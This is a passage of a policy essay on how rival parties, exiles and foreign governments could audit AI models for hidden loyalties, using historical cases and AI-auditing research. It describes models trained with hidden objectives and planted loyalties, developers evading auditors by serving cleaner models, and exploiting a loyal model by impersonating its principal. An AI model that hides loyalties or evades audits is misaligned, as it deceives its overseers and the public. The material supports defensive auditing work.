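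Voting records can't show why members voted as they did. A party may sponsor people who already share its views and so need no instructions. Magar, Rosas and Estévez (2022) returned to the question with a statistical model that lets each member's position shift over time. They call their own interpretation "contested" and say the new evidence is generally, but not entirely, consistent with it.

The PRD's exclusion does not fully explain the dispute of 2006. The margin was tiny, President Vicente Fox, from Calderón's party, had made campaign statements that the electoral court criticised, and business groups had paid for advertisements against López Obrador. Faustino Torres (2015), in *El Instituto Federal Electoral y los claroscuros de su diseño institucional, 1990-2008*, attributes much of the institute's decline to overdue legal and procedural reforms. López Obrador also challenged his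 2012 defeat, by more than six points, when a PRD nominee sat on the council, so he might well have rejected the 2006 result whoever had counted the votes. But the PRD's exclusion gave his supporters a better reason to believe him, because the winner's party was one of the two that had chosen the council.

Congress later brought the PRD back in. A 2007 reform required Congress to replace three council members by December. It couldn't agree on names until February 2008, when it appointed one nominee from each of the three major parties, according to a US embassy cable in Scoop's *IFE Reforms Take Hold* (2008). This restored the balance among the large parties but gave the smaller ones none of the three seats.

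The Mexican council is encouraging for an audit team in one respect, because partisan members ran elections that the parties accepted for several years. Its main weakness was that two of the three large parties could change the membership without the third.

### Members who are neither unionist nor nationalist

Northern Ireland's power-sharing rules guarantee a say to unionists and nationalists by name. Under the Belfast Agreement of 1998, members of the Northern Ireland Assembly designate themselves as unionist, nationalist or other. In 2001 the First Minister and Deputy First Minister stood for election together and needed a majority of all votes, a majority of unionists and a majority of nationalists. The nationalist SDLP had insisted that both communities consent, according to The Irish Times' *Alliance goes for 'short-term fix' as scorn heaped on redesignation*. The demand was reasonable,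 since unionists had governed alone for fifty years.

The vote of a member designated "other" counted towards the overall majority but not towards the separate unionist and nationalist majorities. On 2 November 2001, the Ulster Unionist David Trimble and the SDLP's Mark Durkan stood for First Minister and deputy First Minister. Over 70% of the Assembly supported them, but they fell just short of a majority among unionists, many of whom opposed the Agreement. The Northern Ireland Assembly's record of the debate shows that an Alliance member complained that "arcane rules" would deny an election. Alliance, which draws support from both communities, was designated "other", so its votes for Trimble and Durkan did not count towards the unionist majority they needed.

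Three Alliance members then redesignated themselves as unionists. Jane Morrice of the Women's Coalition, another cross-community party, had already done so. Trimble could now expect 31 "unionist" votes against a possible 30, according to The Irish Times' *Alliance will help Trimble election today*. Opponents delayed the vote with petitions signed by 30 members, but the Assembly elected him on 6 November. The four redesignations changed the result, although none of the four members had changed their mind about Trimble.

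The Alliance leader was not proud of it. In the Alliance Party's *Leaders Speech* the next year, he said his party had had "to pretend to be something that we are not", but he thought there had been no other way to save the Agreement. Unionists who opposed Trimble also had a fair complaint, because the rule was meant to test whether unionists consented, and the deciding votes came from people who did not consider themselves unionists.

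In *Time to Get Rid of Sectional ‘Designations’*, the Alliance Party argued for a weighted majority without any labels. This might have protected both communities at the time. Of the 108 members elected in 1998, 42 were nationalists and 58 were unionists. With a 65% threshold, a proposal would have needed 71 votes if everyone voted. Only 66 members weren't nationalists and only 50 weren't unionists, so neither community could have been overruled if its members voted together. Trimble and Durkan, with over 70% of the vote, would have won on 2 November. But the protection depends on each group's size. If nationalists had held 35 seats, the other 73 members could have outvoted them.

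Bosnia and Herzegovina's constitution is stricter than Northern Ireland's rule. It reserves the 15 seats in one chamber of parliament for five Bosniacs, five Croats and five Serbs, and divides the three-member presidency among the same "constituent peoples". Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, could not stand for either. In *Sejdić and Finci v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this was discrimination. According to 50 Shades of Federalism's *The Discrimination of the “Others” in Bosnia and Herzegovina*, the court later reached the same conclusion about people who identify only as citizens, and about members of the three peoples who live in the wrong part of the country. For example, a Bosniac in Republika Srpska, the Serb-majority region, couldn't stand for the presidency. The categories came from the 1995 peace agreement,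 which was meant above all to stop a war among those three groups.

An inclusion rule that names its factions has the same defect. If a law gave audit seats to "the government, the opposition and the regional parties", a new party that fit none of these categories would have to pose as one of them or stay out. Over time, the law would also become harder to change, because every faction it named would lose something if another were added.

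### Who can keep whom out

A coalition partner isn't necessarily a friend of the suspected principal, as party C showed in the fictional six-party parliament. But German coalition partners usually promise in writing to vote together. If a partner's auditor found that the AI was loyal to the chancellor, he would know that publishing the finding could bring down a government in which his own party held ministries. He would be more useful if he could publish alone. In Northern Ireland, Trimble's and Durkan's parties governed together, but each community had a veto. The vetoes gave the partners far more protection from each other than a German junior partner has, though they also let a few unionists hold up the whole government.

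Most of these arrangements offer little to small parties. Even the PRD was too small to stop the PRI and PAN, and a party with 5% would have even less chance unless the law gave it a seat without a vote. ZDF's model could help a small movement if the legislature put it on the list, but the legislature is unlikely to list a movement that has few supporters there.

Northern Ireland treated a party accused of opposing democracy very differently than Germany did. Sinn Féin had close ties to the IRA, which had not disarmed when the party's first two ministers took office in 1999. The D'Hondt formula gave the party its seats in the government, so its opponents had no vote on the appointments. The Assembly could exclude a party that broke its commitment to peaceful and democratic means, but only with support from both communities, so unionists could not remove Sinn Féin by themselves.

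A similar rule for audit teams would give each party its seat automatically and require the opposition's consent to exclude one. The effect would depend on how the rule counted consent. In the Bundestag elected in 2025, the opposition won 302 seats, of which the AfD had 152, the Greens 85, the Left 64 and the Danish minority's party one. If exclusion needed a majority of opposition members, the AfD, with just over half of them, could block its own exclusion and join the government in excluding the Left. If it needed the consent of two of the three larger opposition parties, the Greens and the Left could join the government in excluding the AfD.

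## States without a tolerated opposition: exiles, foreign governments and civil society

Unlike the AfD, opponents of an authoritarian government often can't sue, campaign or nominate the same people again. Suppose Ames takes power permanently, bans Brandt's party and registers two new parties whose leaders praise her. If every legal party had an audit seat, the new parties would send auditors, while Brandt's engineers would be in prison or abroad.

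### Legal parties that can't oppose

China has eight legal parties besides the Communist Party. All eight accept Communist leadership, and the party's United Front Work Department supervises them. Their members sit in the National People's Congress, which in March 2023 gave Xi Jinping a third term as president by 2,952 votes to none. Judged by credentials alone, they would make a respectable audit team. One of them, the Jiusan Society, recruits mainly scientists and engineers. Wan Gang, who led another, was China's minister of science and technology for over a decade.

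Auditors from China's officially permitted minor parties might search honestly for loyalty to a foreign state or to the owner of a private technology company, but looking for loyalty to Xi Jinping would be dangerous for them. In 1957, leaders of the China Democratic League offered criticism at Mao Zedong's invitation, and the government then denounced them as rightists and removed them from their posts. When activists tried to register a real opposition party in 1998, courts sentenced its founders to up to 13 years in prison.

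Hong Kong shows how a government can leave an opposition party legal and still keep it out of the legislature. In 2021 Beijing rewrote the city's election law so that only "patriots" could stand. A committee of officials and appointees vets every candidate with the help of the national security police, and no court can review its decisions. That December it rejected only one of 154 candidates, but many well-known democrats were in jail or abroad by then, and the Democratic Party fielded nobody. The party remained legal until its members voted to dissolve it in December 2025. Until then, a rule based on registration would have given it a place on the audit team, while a rule based on seats in the legislature would not.

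Venezuela's government, then led by Nicolás Maduro, used the courts to take over its opponents' parties. In June and July 2020 the supreme court replaced the leaders of three of the main opposition parties and gave the new leaders control of the parties' names and symbols. It put Justice First, for example, under José Brito, whom the party had expelled months earlier over corruption allegations that he denied. The ousted leaders boycotted the parliamentary election that December, but Democratic Action ran under its old name with its court-appointed leadership and won a few seats.

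Requiring a record of voting against the government would exclude China's eight parties. But it would also exclude Hong Kong's Democratic Party after 2021, when it had no legislators to cast votes, and it would admit Venezuela's captured parties, which inherited a long record of real opposition along with their names. It would be safer to give the seat to the leaders whom a party's members last chose freely, though this works only for a few years, until those leaders die, quarrel or lose touch with the country.

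### How the Council of Europe chose Russian exiles

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), which brings together legislators from 46 countries, has worked with both a state-approved Russian opposition and an exiled one. Russia's old delegation included every faction in its parliament, but none of them opposed the regime, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Europe's new gamble on Russia's exiles, explained*. The Council expelled Russia in March 2022. In October 2025, PACE created a platform for dialogue with Russian opponents in exile. Participants may attend committee meetings and speak if the chair allows, but they cannot vote.

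PACE's resolution *Russian democratic forces* (2025) sets 15 criteria for inclusion. Participants must live in exile, have publicly opposed the regime and be working to replace it. They must recognise Ukraine's borders, including Crimea, and support a special tribunal for Russia's war. They must not have taken money from Russian state entities. Anyone who held a state post after 2014 must have convincingly renounced it. Most participants must also have signed the Berlin Declaration, a 2023 statement that condemns the war and calls Vladimir Putin's regime illegitimate.

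An audit team should be careful about copying the ban on state money. The exiles who know most about a Russian state bank's AI model are engineers who used to work on it, and the ban could disqualify them because the bank paid their salaries.

In the resolution, PACE asked exile organisations to agree on a list of candidates. PACE's president would propose participants from that list, the Bureau, its executive body, would approve them, and the full assembly would ratify them. According to Meduza (2026), in practice people could also apply on their own, and an endorsement from a recognised anti-war organisation was optional but helpful. The Moscow Times' *Council of Europe Assembly Approves Candidates for Russian Anti-War Platform* (2026) reports that candidates backed by any of four opposition groups had preference. PACE never published the full list of applicants, but the most complete unofficial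 list had around 80 names. In January 2026, PACE picked 15 people for one year.

Four groups had negotiated with PACE since 2022, and the best known of them, the late Alexei Navalny's Anti-Corruption Foundation, stayed out. It objected that PACE would appoint the participants instead of having them elected, and that the rules favoured some groups over others. It particularly disliked the Berlin Declaration, which the rival Anti-War Committee had drafted. Russian Election Monitor's *Why is Russia’s PACE Platform, which is supposed to represent the Russia* (2026) says that the two groups have long-standing ideological disagreements. The foundation had a point, because using the declaration made the Anti-War Committee's competitors endorse the committee's document. PACE could reasonably require participants to condemn the war, but it could have written its own sentence for them to endorse.

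The committee's most prominent member, the former oil magnate Mikhail Khodorkovsky, also tried to influence who got the seats. Natalia Arno, who runs the Free Russia Foundation, said he had proposed that her foundation, his committee and Garry Kasparov's Free Russia Forum submit a single list. She refused, but people from those three organisations got six of the ten general seats. One went to Lyubov Sobol, who had worked for Navalny's foundation until 2021 and applied without its backing. Like the Republicans whom Pelosi chose for the January 6 committee, she knew the absent faction well but didn't represent it.

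#### Seats for minority peoples

The other five seats went to representatives of Russia's Indigenous peoples and national minorities. The Ukrainian legislator Oleksii Honcharenko says in Ukrinform's *PACE’s ‘Russian democrats’ platform draws strong reservations from Ukraine* that Ukrainian members pushed for this quota through amendments, though the Ukrainian delegation didn't vote for the resolution. The quota ends once PACE sets up a separate platform for these peoples.

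PACE was right to exempt the five from signing the Berlin Declaration. The declaration calls for Russia's internationally recognised borders, and Eurasia Daily Monitor's *PACE Establishes Platform for Russian Opposition Delegation* explains that many regional activists read this as support for a Russia still run from Moscow. Some participants want the republics to be free to leave. Khodorkovsky wants to keep Russia whole and has threatened to send troops to separatist regions if he came to power. The Komi activist Lana Pylayeva would therefore have more reason than most of the Moscow politicians to check whether an AI model secretly served a future Khodorkovsky government.

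The quota left other people out. Sergey Antonov, from a group of regional opposition politicians, complained that nearly 100 million Russians outside the two largest cities and the national republics would have no voice. He proposed capping Moscow and St Petersburg at 15% of the seats, but PACE didn't reply. The Chechen leader Djamboulat Souleimanov, who applied unsuccessfully to join the platform, says in Ukrinform's *Imperialist politicians join PACE platform for dialogue with Russians* that it represents oppressed peoples only formally.

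PACE can also suspend participants. In April 2026 the Chechen participant Ruslan Kutayev said he had no desire to look into the plight of women and LGBTQ+ people who flee violence in Chechnya, and he refused to condemn "honour killings". Kasparov's forum, which had two nominees on the platform, was among his critics. PACE's new president, Petra Bayr, called the complaints "substantiated" and suspended him, but did not specify which criteria he had broken, according to OC Media's *PACE suspends Chechen activist after comments in support of ‘honour killings’*. Kutayev later said he did not condone violence and had been describing attitudes in Chechen society. The Moscow Times' *PACE keeps Chechen dissident on advisory panel* (2026) reports that in May the Bureau kept him on and decided that participants must sign a commitment to the Council's values.

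The complaints were serious, and sharing the Council's values was already a criterion. But if an audit team let its chair suspend members without naming the rule they had broken, a faction could use complaints to remove a rival while the team examined the model's weights.

#### Whom the exiles represent

The political scientist Ekaterina Schulmann told Meduza that the participants represent only themselves. Belarusian exiles have a leader, Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya, whose claim rests on the 2020 presidential election, but the Russians have nobody comparable. Khodorkovsky and Kasparov would like anti-war Russians to elect future participants. Schulmann doubts that such an election could be both safe and credible. In The Moscow Times' *Russia’s Opposition Has Representation in PACE. Can They Achieve Anything?* (2026), she says that an open vote would expose the voters and that making it anonymous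 to protect them would make the result less legitimate.

This objection is weaker for an audit team, because evidence counts no matter who finds it. Nearly all 15 participants have strong reasons to look for loyalty to Putin in the AI, but less reason to look for loyalty to Khodorkovsky, who funds opposition work, or to the European governments that many exiles depend on for visas.

Exile groups are also easy to infiltrate. In 2024 a New York jury convicted Wang Shujun, a co-founder of a Chinese pro-democracy group, of secretly passing information about other dissidents to Chinese intelligence. PACE requires a public record of dissent, but Wang had one, so this requirement would not have exposed him. Exiles should therefore undergo individual security checks if they want the weights of a private model, but not if they only test public models.

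People still in Russia can't take part because the rule requires exile. Several opposition politicians there told Meduza that the platform would change nothing inside the country. Taking part would also be dangerous for them. Russian investigators opened criminal cases against Khodorkovsky and 22 members of the Anti-War Committee, and cited cooperation with PACE as evidence.

### Two claimants for Myanmar's seat

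PACE had to choose among exiles who had never governed. The United Nations faced a different problem after Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021, because the country already had an ambassador in New York, Kyaw Moe Tun, whom Aung San Suu Kyi's elected government had appointed. The army dismissed him the day after he appealed to the world not to accept the coup, but he has kept the seat.

The UN General Assembly has a Credentials Committee of nine states that checks who may speak for each member. When two governments claim the same seat, the committee can accept one of them or defer the decision. During a deferral, the current representative keeps the seat. The committee deferred its decision on Myanmar in 2021, and the assembly agreed without a vote, according to UN News' *General Assembly defers decision on Afghanistan and Myanmar seats*. Mizzima's *UN General Assembly keeps Ambassador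 Kyaw Moe Tun as Myanmar’s UN representative* (2025) reports that the committee deferred again in 2025 after receiving two sets of credentials.

The military-backed government tried again in September 2026. It accused Kyaw Moe Tun of "illegal activities" and said it was seeking legal action against him through Interpol and American agencies, according to The Straits Times' *Myanmar government revokes status and seeks action against UN envoy*. He kept the seat, as DVB's *Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun retains Myanmar’s seat at the United Nations* (2026) confirms. Burma Campaign UK's *UNGA Keeps Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun* (2026) calls this a public rejection of the army's leader, but that may read too much into it. The committee includes China, Russia and the United States, and all three can accept leaving things as they are without endorsing either side.

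Deferral helped the elected government because its ambassador refused to follow the army. If he had obeyed, the same procedure would probably have kept the army's representative in the seat. Deferral also has drawbacks. Human Rights Myanmar's *Myanmar’s delayed UPR shows more failed UN protection* says the dispute over who represents Myanmar has effectively frozen the UN's main review of the country's human rights record.

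An audit team needs a rule for party splits before one happens. If two groups both claim to be Brandt's party, leaving the current auditor in place is quick and doesn't require anyone to judge between them. But that auditor may already answer to Ames, as Venezuela's captured parties did to Maduro. It would be safer to let both groups propose tests and inspect the results, but give neither access to the weights until someone independent has decided between them.

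### How states admit civil society at the UN

Trade unions, churches and human rights groups sometimes survive where opposition parties don't, and they may know more about how a model treats ordinary people. But someone has to check that they are independent. At the UN, the 19 states on the Committee on NGOs do this. Organisations apply to the committee for "consultative status", which lets them attend meetings, submit statements and speak at the Human Rights Council. Its members for 2023 to 2026 include China, Cuba and Eritrea as well as Britain and the United States.

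The committee prefers to decide by consensus and rarely needs to reject an applicant, because any member can delay an application by asking about the applicant's funding, projects or website wording. The application then usually waits until the next session, months later, and once the applicant answers, a member can ask another question. The International Dalit Solidarity Network, which campaigns against caste discrimination, applied in 2007 and received about a hundred questions, all from India. It got its status 15 years later, when the committee's parent body, the 54-member Economic and Social Council, overruled the committee.

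Government-run groups get through the same procedure more easily. An applicant must have existed for two years, have a constitution and officers, and disclose its funding. It may have government-appointed members, as long as they don't interfere with its freedom to express its views. A group that officials set up can meet these conditions on paper, and its own government won't ask awkward questions. In *China Targets* (2025), the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists examined 106 organisations with consultative status from mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan, and found that 59 had close ties to the Chinese government or the Communist Party.

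Western members can also ask questions, so they could delay a government-run group in the same way. In practice delay hurts independent groups more, because they have less money and can't wait 15 years. If an audit team used this procedure, a government that wanted to protect its model could keep out a hostile organisation without a veto, by asking for the organisation's accounts until the audit was over. A deadline would help, after which a group would be admitted unless a majority voted against it. This default should only cover low access levels, because it would also let in government-run groups.

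### Foreign governments as auditors

A foreign government can check an AI model for a loyalty that nobody in the model's home country dares to mention, and it has the money to hire good engineers. In September 2025, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the models on its own computers, so DeepSeek could not see the questions or change the answers.

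CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives about four times as often as the American models it tested. In simulated hijacking tests, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions. Later in 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it was heavily censored in Chinese but far less so in English. An auditor who asked only in English would have missed most of the censorship.

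CAISI mostly measured an overt loyalty, along with some security weaknesses, and its results don't show a secret loyalty. Chinese rules from 2023 openly require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and the effect on answers about Tiananmen Square is well known.

In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike found that the DeepSeek-R1 model wrote insecure code more often when a prompt mentioned subjects such as Tibet, the Uyghurs or the banned Falun Gong movement. Without these subjects, 19% of the model's answers contained serious vulnerabilities. The figure was 27% for one task that was set in Tibet. No published rule requires this, and CrowdStrike thought it was more likely an accidental side effect of political training than deliberate sabotage. CrowdStrike had the model's weights but couldn't settle the question because DeepSeek had not released the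 training data.

Britain's inspection of the Chinese telecoms company Huawei is a better precedent for a private product. From 2010 a centre in Banbury, which Huawei owned and paid for, employed staff with British security clearance to examine the company's source code. A board chaired by British cyber-security officials reported on the centre's work. In 2019 the board described serious defects in Huawei's engineering, but the officials said they did not believe Chinese state interference had caused them. They were judging a product from a rival state and declined to accuse that state without evidence. The centre also struggled to confirm that the code it examined was the code running in British networks, and auditors of an AI model would have the same problem.

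#### Reasons to find, invent, hide or exploit a loyalty

A foreign rival is attractive as an auditor because it may have a motive to publish what it finds. If a neighbouring country wants Ames gone, and its intelligence service tests the drafting assistant and finds that it favours her, the country may publish the evidence.

The neighbour could also falsely accuse a model that has no hidden loyalty. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI exports, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the DeepSeek report to argue that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". China has similar incentives. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over an alleged backdoor in the H20 chip but published no evidence, and Nvidia denied the allegation. A false accusation is fairly easy to check if the model's weights are public, because engineers in a third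 country can run the same prompts. If the weights are private, the accused developer has to give others access or rely on its own denial.

It is harder to catch an auditor hiding a loyalty they have found. A foreign intelligence service that found a loyalty to Ames could say nothing and blackmail her with it. The US National Security Agency similarly kept quiet about a flaw in Microsoft Windows, which it used for more than five years. It told Microsoft only after somebody had stolen the tool that exploited the flaw. Criminals and states then used the stolen tool, including in the 2017 WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals.

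A foreign intelligence service could also learn to use a model's loyalty to Ames. Around 2012, intruders changed one constant in the encryption software of Juniper Networks, an American maker of firewalls. Many cryptographers believe the software already contained a weakness that the National Security Agency had designed. The change let the intruders read traffic without building their own backdoor. Similarly, if a model obeys instructions that seem to come from Ames, the service could use it by impersonating her, without retraining it.

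The more useful a model is to a hostile intelligence service, the more reason the service has to keep quiet about a flaw in it. The service can cause embarrassment by publishing a loyalty it finds in a chatbot that recommends films, but it would probably gain more by keeping quiet about one in a model that a defence ministry relies on. This is a reason not to give a hostile government confidential access to weights, however strong its motive to search. The government can still publish what it finds in public models, and people who don't share its interests should check its claims.

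#### Whom a foreign government can't speak for

The US government's tests of Chinese models concentrate on its own concerns, such as Taiwan, security and censorship. American officials have little reason to test whether a Chinese hiring model marks down people who have organised strikes, or favours one official's network within the Communist Party over another's. They also can't speak for Chinese citizens who oppose Xi but resent American chip controls. If everyone affected deserves a say, a foreign government might be entitled to a hearing for its own interests, but not to represent another country's citizens.

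A foreign government can also stop asking if it wants a trade deal more than an answer about strikes. Its support can endanger the people it means to help, as the Russian cases against the Anti-War Committee show.

The United Nations' new scientific panel on AI is meant to avoid national representation. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 with 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. After an open call that drew more than 2,600 applicants, the Secretary-General proposed a list of 40 based on expertise, with attention to gender and geography. No more than two members may share a nationality or employer. In February 2026 the assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

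These rules would stop any single country from filling an audit team, but they treat nationality as a measure of independence. A Russian exile and a scientist at a Russian state institute would presumably count towards the same limit of two. An applicant out of favour with her government also needs a Secretary-General willing to offend it. The panel summarises research and has no power to demand a model's weights, so states may have cared less about its membership than they would about an audit team's.

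### Public weights and private ones

Exiles, small groups and foreign governments can do far more with a model whose weights are public, and they don't need a seat on the audit team to do it.

| What outsiders have | What they can do | What they still can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Public weights | Run any number of tests in private, study the model's internals, compare versions | Usually the training data and code, and whether an official copy is the same |
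| A public app or interface | Ask questions and compare the answers | The weights, the training data, and any hidden instructions or filters |
| Supervised access, as at Banbury | Examine whatever the developer supplies | Anything the developer holds back, and whether the deployed version matches |

Auditors who test a model through the developer's interface are in the weakest position, because the developer can see who is asking. The developer could block accounts that send a thousand pairs of prompts about Ames and Brandt, or give them a cleaner model. Some American developers don't offer their services in China or Russia, so auditors there would have to hide their location. Public weights remove these obstacles, but someone other than the developer can alter a downloaded model and pass it on, as Kwon and colleagues' planted loyalties show. An accuser should therefore state exactly which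 file it tested.

Sber, a bank controlled by the Russian state, has published the weights of some of its GigaChat models. Russian engineers in exile could download one and test whether it treats Putin's critics differently in Russian than in English. But they couldn't tell whether a ministry in Moscow uses the same version. Someone inside the ministry would have to send them its model's answers, at far greater risk than any member of the platform in Strasbourg faces.

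## Experiments on what a panel's membership changes

The argument for seating rivals assumes that they have an advantage in knowing where to look. For example, Russian engineers who download GigaChat already have a suspect in mind, while an auditor from a distant country might not know where to start. The argument also assumes that a politically mixed team judges better or earns more trust than other teams. Researchers have tested parts of these assumptions, mostly with AI agents, survey respondents and volunteers on social media instead of party representatives.

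### Knowing whom to suspect

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams of auditors the same AI model without telling them what was wrong with it. The model's hidden objective was to get high scores from the automated system that graded its answers, even when users would have wanted something else. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found it. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that these were the teams with access to the model's weights and training data.

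Only one team failed, so its failure could be due to bad luck or less skill instead of less access. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so it's hard to tell which helped more. Nobody told any team what to suspect, so the game doesn't show whether starting with a suspicion helps.

Four teams are too few to compare many conditions, so Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI agent do the auditing. They prepared 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. The agent audited every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each audit, which counted as a success if any guess was right.

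The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which had a second AI model write many varied texts for the audited model to continue, raised the rate to 58%. Tools that used the audited model's weights helped less, and they made the agent slightly worse on the models that were hardest to audit. Sheshadri and colleagues report that ordinary questions often failed to bring out the pro-Russian behaviour at all, so the agent had no chance to identify it.

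These results seem to conflict with those of the human teams, whose success apparently depended on access. But the agent never saw any training data, so perhaps the data helped the human teams more than the weights did. Human experts may also make better use of weights than this agent, which ran on one of Anthropic's smaller models.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that it is easy to check whether evidence fits a hypothesis but hard to come up with the right one. One of the hidden behaviours they tested was to give Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise and treat everyone else normally. The agent rarely noticed this in ordinary conversation. Another tool made the model write the messages it expected from users, and the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated staff of different AI companies, and identified the favouritism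 in 15 of 16 audits of one version of the model and 14 of 16 of another. An engineer from a competing company might have suspected favouritism and made that comparison from the start.

But a wrong suspicion can misdirect an audit. When the agent read summaries of an earlier automated audit, it asked the model only about a third as many questions, and in half of these audits it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries. It got better at spotting models that deferred to users' mistakes (41 of 64 audits instead of 17) and worse at spotting models that held back information to protect animals (37 instead of 60). Brandt's engineer could likewise spend a whole audit on Ames while the model served somebody else.

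More direct evidence is scarce. Other researchers reported in 2026 that auditors questioning a model did better when told whom it favoured, but still did poorly.

A correct suspicion could help an auditor a lot and still leave most audits unsuccessful. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40 people and companies could plausibly be the principal, an auditor has time to test ten of them, and a test of the right one exposes the loyalty 20% of the time. An auditor with no idea whom to suspect has a 5% chance of success. A rival who starts with the right name has a 20% chance, which is four times as high.

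So a seat may be valuable for the suspicions a faction brings, although the faction can also pass those on without a seat. A list of suspects can't replace the training data, because an auditor who can search the data might find the examples that taught the model its loyalty even without guessing the principal. If Brandt's party had to choose between its own engineer, who could only question the model, and a neutral one who had the data and accepted the party's list of suspects, the neutral engineer would probably be more likely to find something. But this is an inference from one game with four teams and a hidden objective that wasn't political.

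### Balanced crowds of fact-checkers

Brandt's party might not believe the neutral engineer, and professional fact-checkers in the United States also face distrust. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, cite a survey in which 70% of Republicans considered fact-checkers biased. The researchers tested whether ordinary people from both parties could do the work instead.

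In February 2020, researchers recruited 1,128 Americans online and asked each to judge the accuracy of 20 news articles from the headline and opening lines alone. The articles came from a set of 207 that Facebook's systems had picked out, often because they seemed likely to be false or were spreading fast. Three professional fact-checkers researched all 207.

The professionals' ratings correlated with each other at 0.62, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Eight laypeople from a politically balanced group also knew each article's publisher, and their average rating correlated with the professionals' average at 0.58, close enough to 0.62 that the difference could be chance. With 22 laypeople the correlation was 0.66, significantly higher than among the professionals. A balanced group of 26 had an 86% chance of giving a higher rating to an article that most of the professionals called true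 than to one that most of them didn't.

The study by Allen and colleagues is good evidence that a balanced group can judge well, but balance may not be the reason. Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than Republicans did, and a group of Democrats alone did about as well as a balanced one, though Allen and colleagues also cite experiments in which balanced groups did better than one-party groups. The gap between the parties is hard to interpret, because anyone who thinks fact-checkers lean left will see it as confirmation. The clearest advantage of a balanced group is that Republicans can't dismiss it as a group of Democrats.

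Averaging made these crowds accurate by cancelling out individual errors, but in a loyalty audit it could also hide one auditor's discovery. Suppose 25 auditors see nothing wrong with the drafting assistant and rate its neutrality at 6 out of 7. Another auditor finds the training examples that taught it to favour Ames and rates it at 1. The average is 5.8, and the model passes.

Allen and colleagues point out that America's two parties are about the same size, so neither heavily outweighs the other in an average. Elsewhere, a method like theirs would need some way to stop a majority from certifying falsehoods about a small minority. They also didn't expect many people to distort their ratings for political ends, partly because most Americans don't care that much about politics. That reason presumably wouldn't apply to auditors chosen by a party.

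### How Republicans and Democrats rate AI answers

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had members of both parties judge AI models. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans made 180,126 evaluations of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. The participants compared the answers head to head without knowing which model had written each one.

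Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all the models leaned left on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, and saw it in models from all eight companies, while Democrats saw one in models from seven. Respondents perceived OpenAI's models as four times as slanted as Google's, which were close to neutral on average. When the researchers told models to take a neutral stance, people found the answers less biased and of higher quality.

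In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a later round with models released by late summer 2025. Republicans again saw more left-wing slant than Democrats did, but Democrats still saw it in three of the five models. Republicans, Democrats and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers without a slant. Developers can't easily replace these raters with AI, because models' ratings of slant often differ from people's.

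Democrats who say that a model leans left are admitting a bias toward their own side, which makes their rating more convincing than the same rating from Republicans. A one-party panel can't show that the two parties agree on the direction of the slant. But the parties disagreed about how large it was, so they would probably also disagree about how much slant an audit should tolerate.

A model's general slant may also reveal little about its loyalty to a particular person. In Hall's later round, people rated Grok the most left-leaning of the models, although Musk campaigns against "woke" AI. Grok 4 had looked up Musk's opinions that summer. Somebody reading anonymous answers on 30 general topics would probably not notice those searches, and Forum AI's bipartisan panel, which also judges answers, might have missed them too.

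### Finding opponents in their past ratings

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall compared people by party. Community Notes, a fact-checking system on the social network X, identifies opponents without asking about anyone's politics. Volunteers write short notes that correct a post or add context, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X aims to show a note to the public only if people who usually disagree with each other agree that it is helpful. Of the five tests for a rival, this test is the closest to a record of disagreement.

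The software predicts every rating with one formula:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater term + note term + (rater factor × note factor)

The overall mean reflects how generous volunteers are on average, and the rater term reflects how generous this rater is. The rater and the note each have a factor, a positive or negative number that represents a viewpoint. If the two factors have the same sign, their product is positive and the predicted rating goes up. The note term measures how helpful people find the note after the formula accounts for shared viewpoint.

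The software sets all the terms and factors itself, adjusting them until its predictions are as close as possible to the real ratings. It also penalises large values, and the penalty on the terms is five times that on the factors, according to Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*. The software therefore attributes approval to shared viewpoint where it can, and a note gets a high note term only where it can't. X's basic rule is to publish a note if its note term is above 0.4 and its factor is between −0.5 and 0.5, according to Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*.

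Suppose Anna and Ben rated two old notes as helpful and two others as not helpful, while Carla and Dev did the reverse. If helpful counts as 1 and not helpful as 0, the mean rating is 0.5. The software can reproduce these ratings by giving Anna and Ben a factor of 1, Carla and Dev a factor of −1, the first two notes a factor of 0.5 and the other two −0.5. For the first note, the prediction is 0.5 + (1 × 0.5) = 1 for Anna and 0.5 + (−1 × 0.5) = 0 for Carla. The software has separated Anna and Ben, who vote for Brandt, from Carla and Dev, who vote for Ames, using only their ratings.

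The drafting assistant is now accused of favouring Ames in two new notes, and each note gets 100 ratings from people in these camps. To simplify the arithmetic, all rater terms are zero and there is no penalty on large values.

| | First accusation | Second accusation |
|---|---|---|
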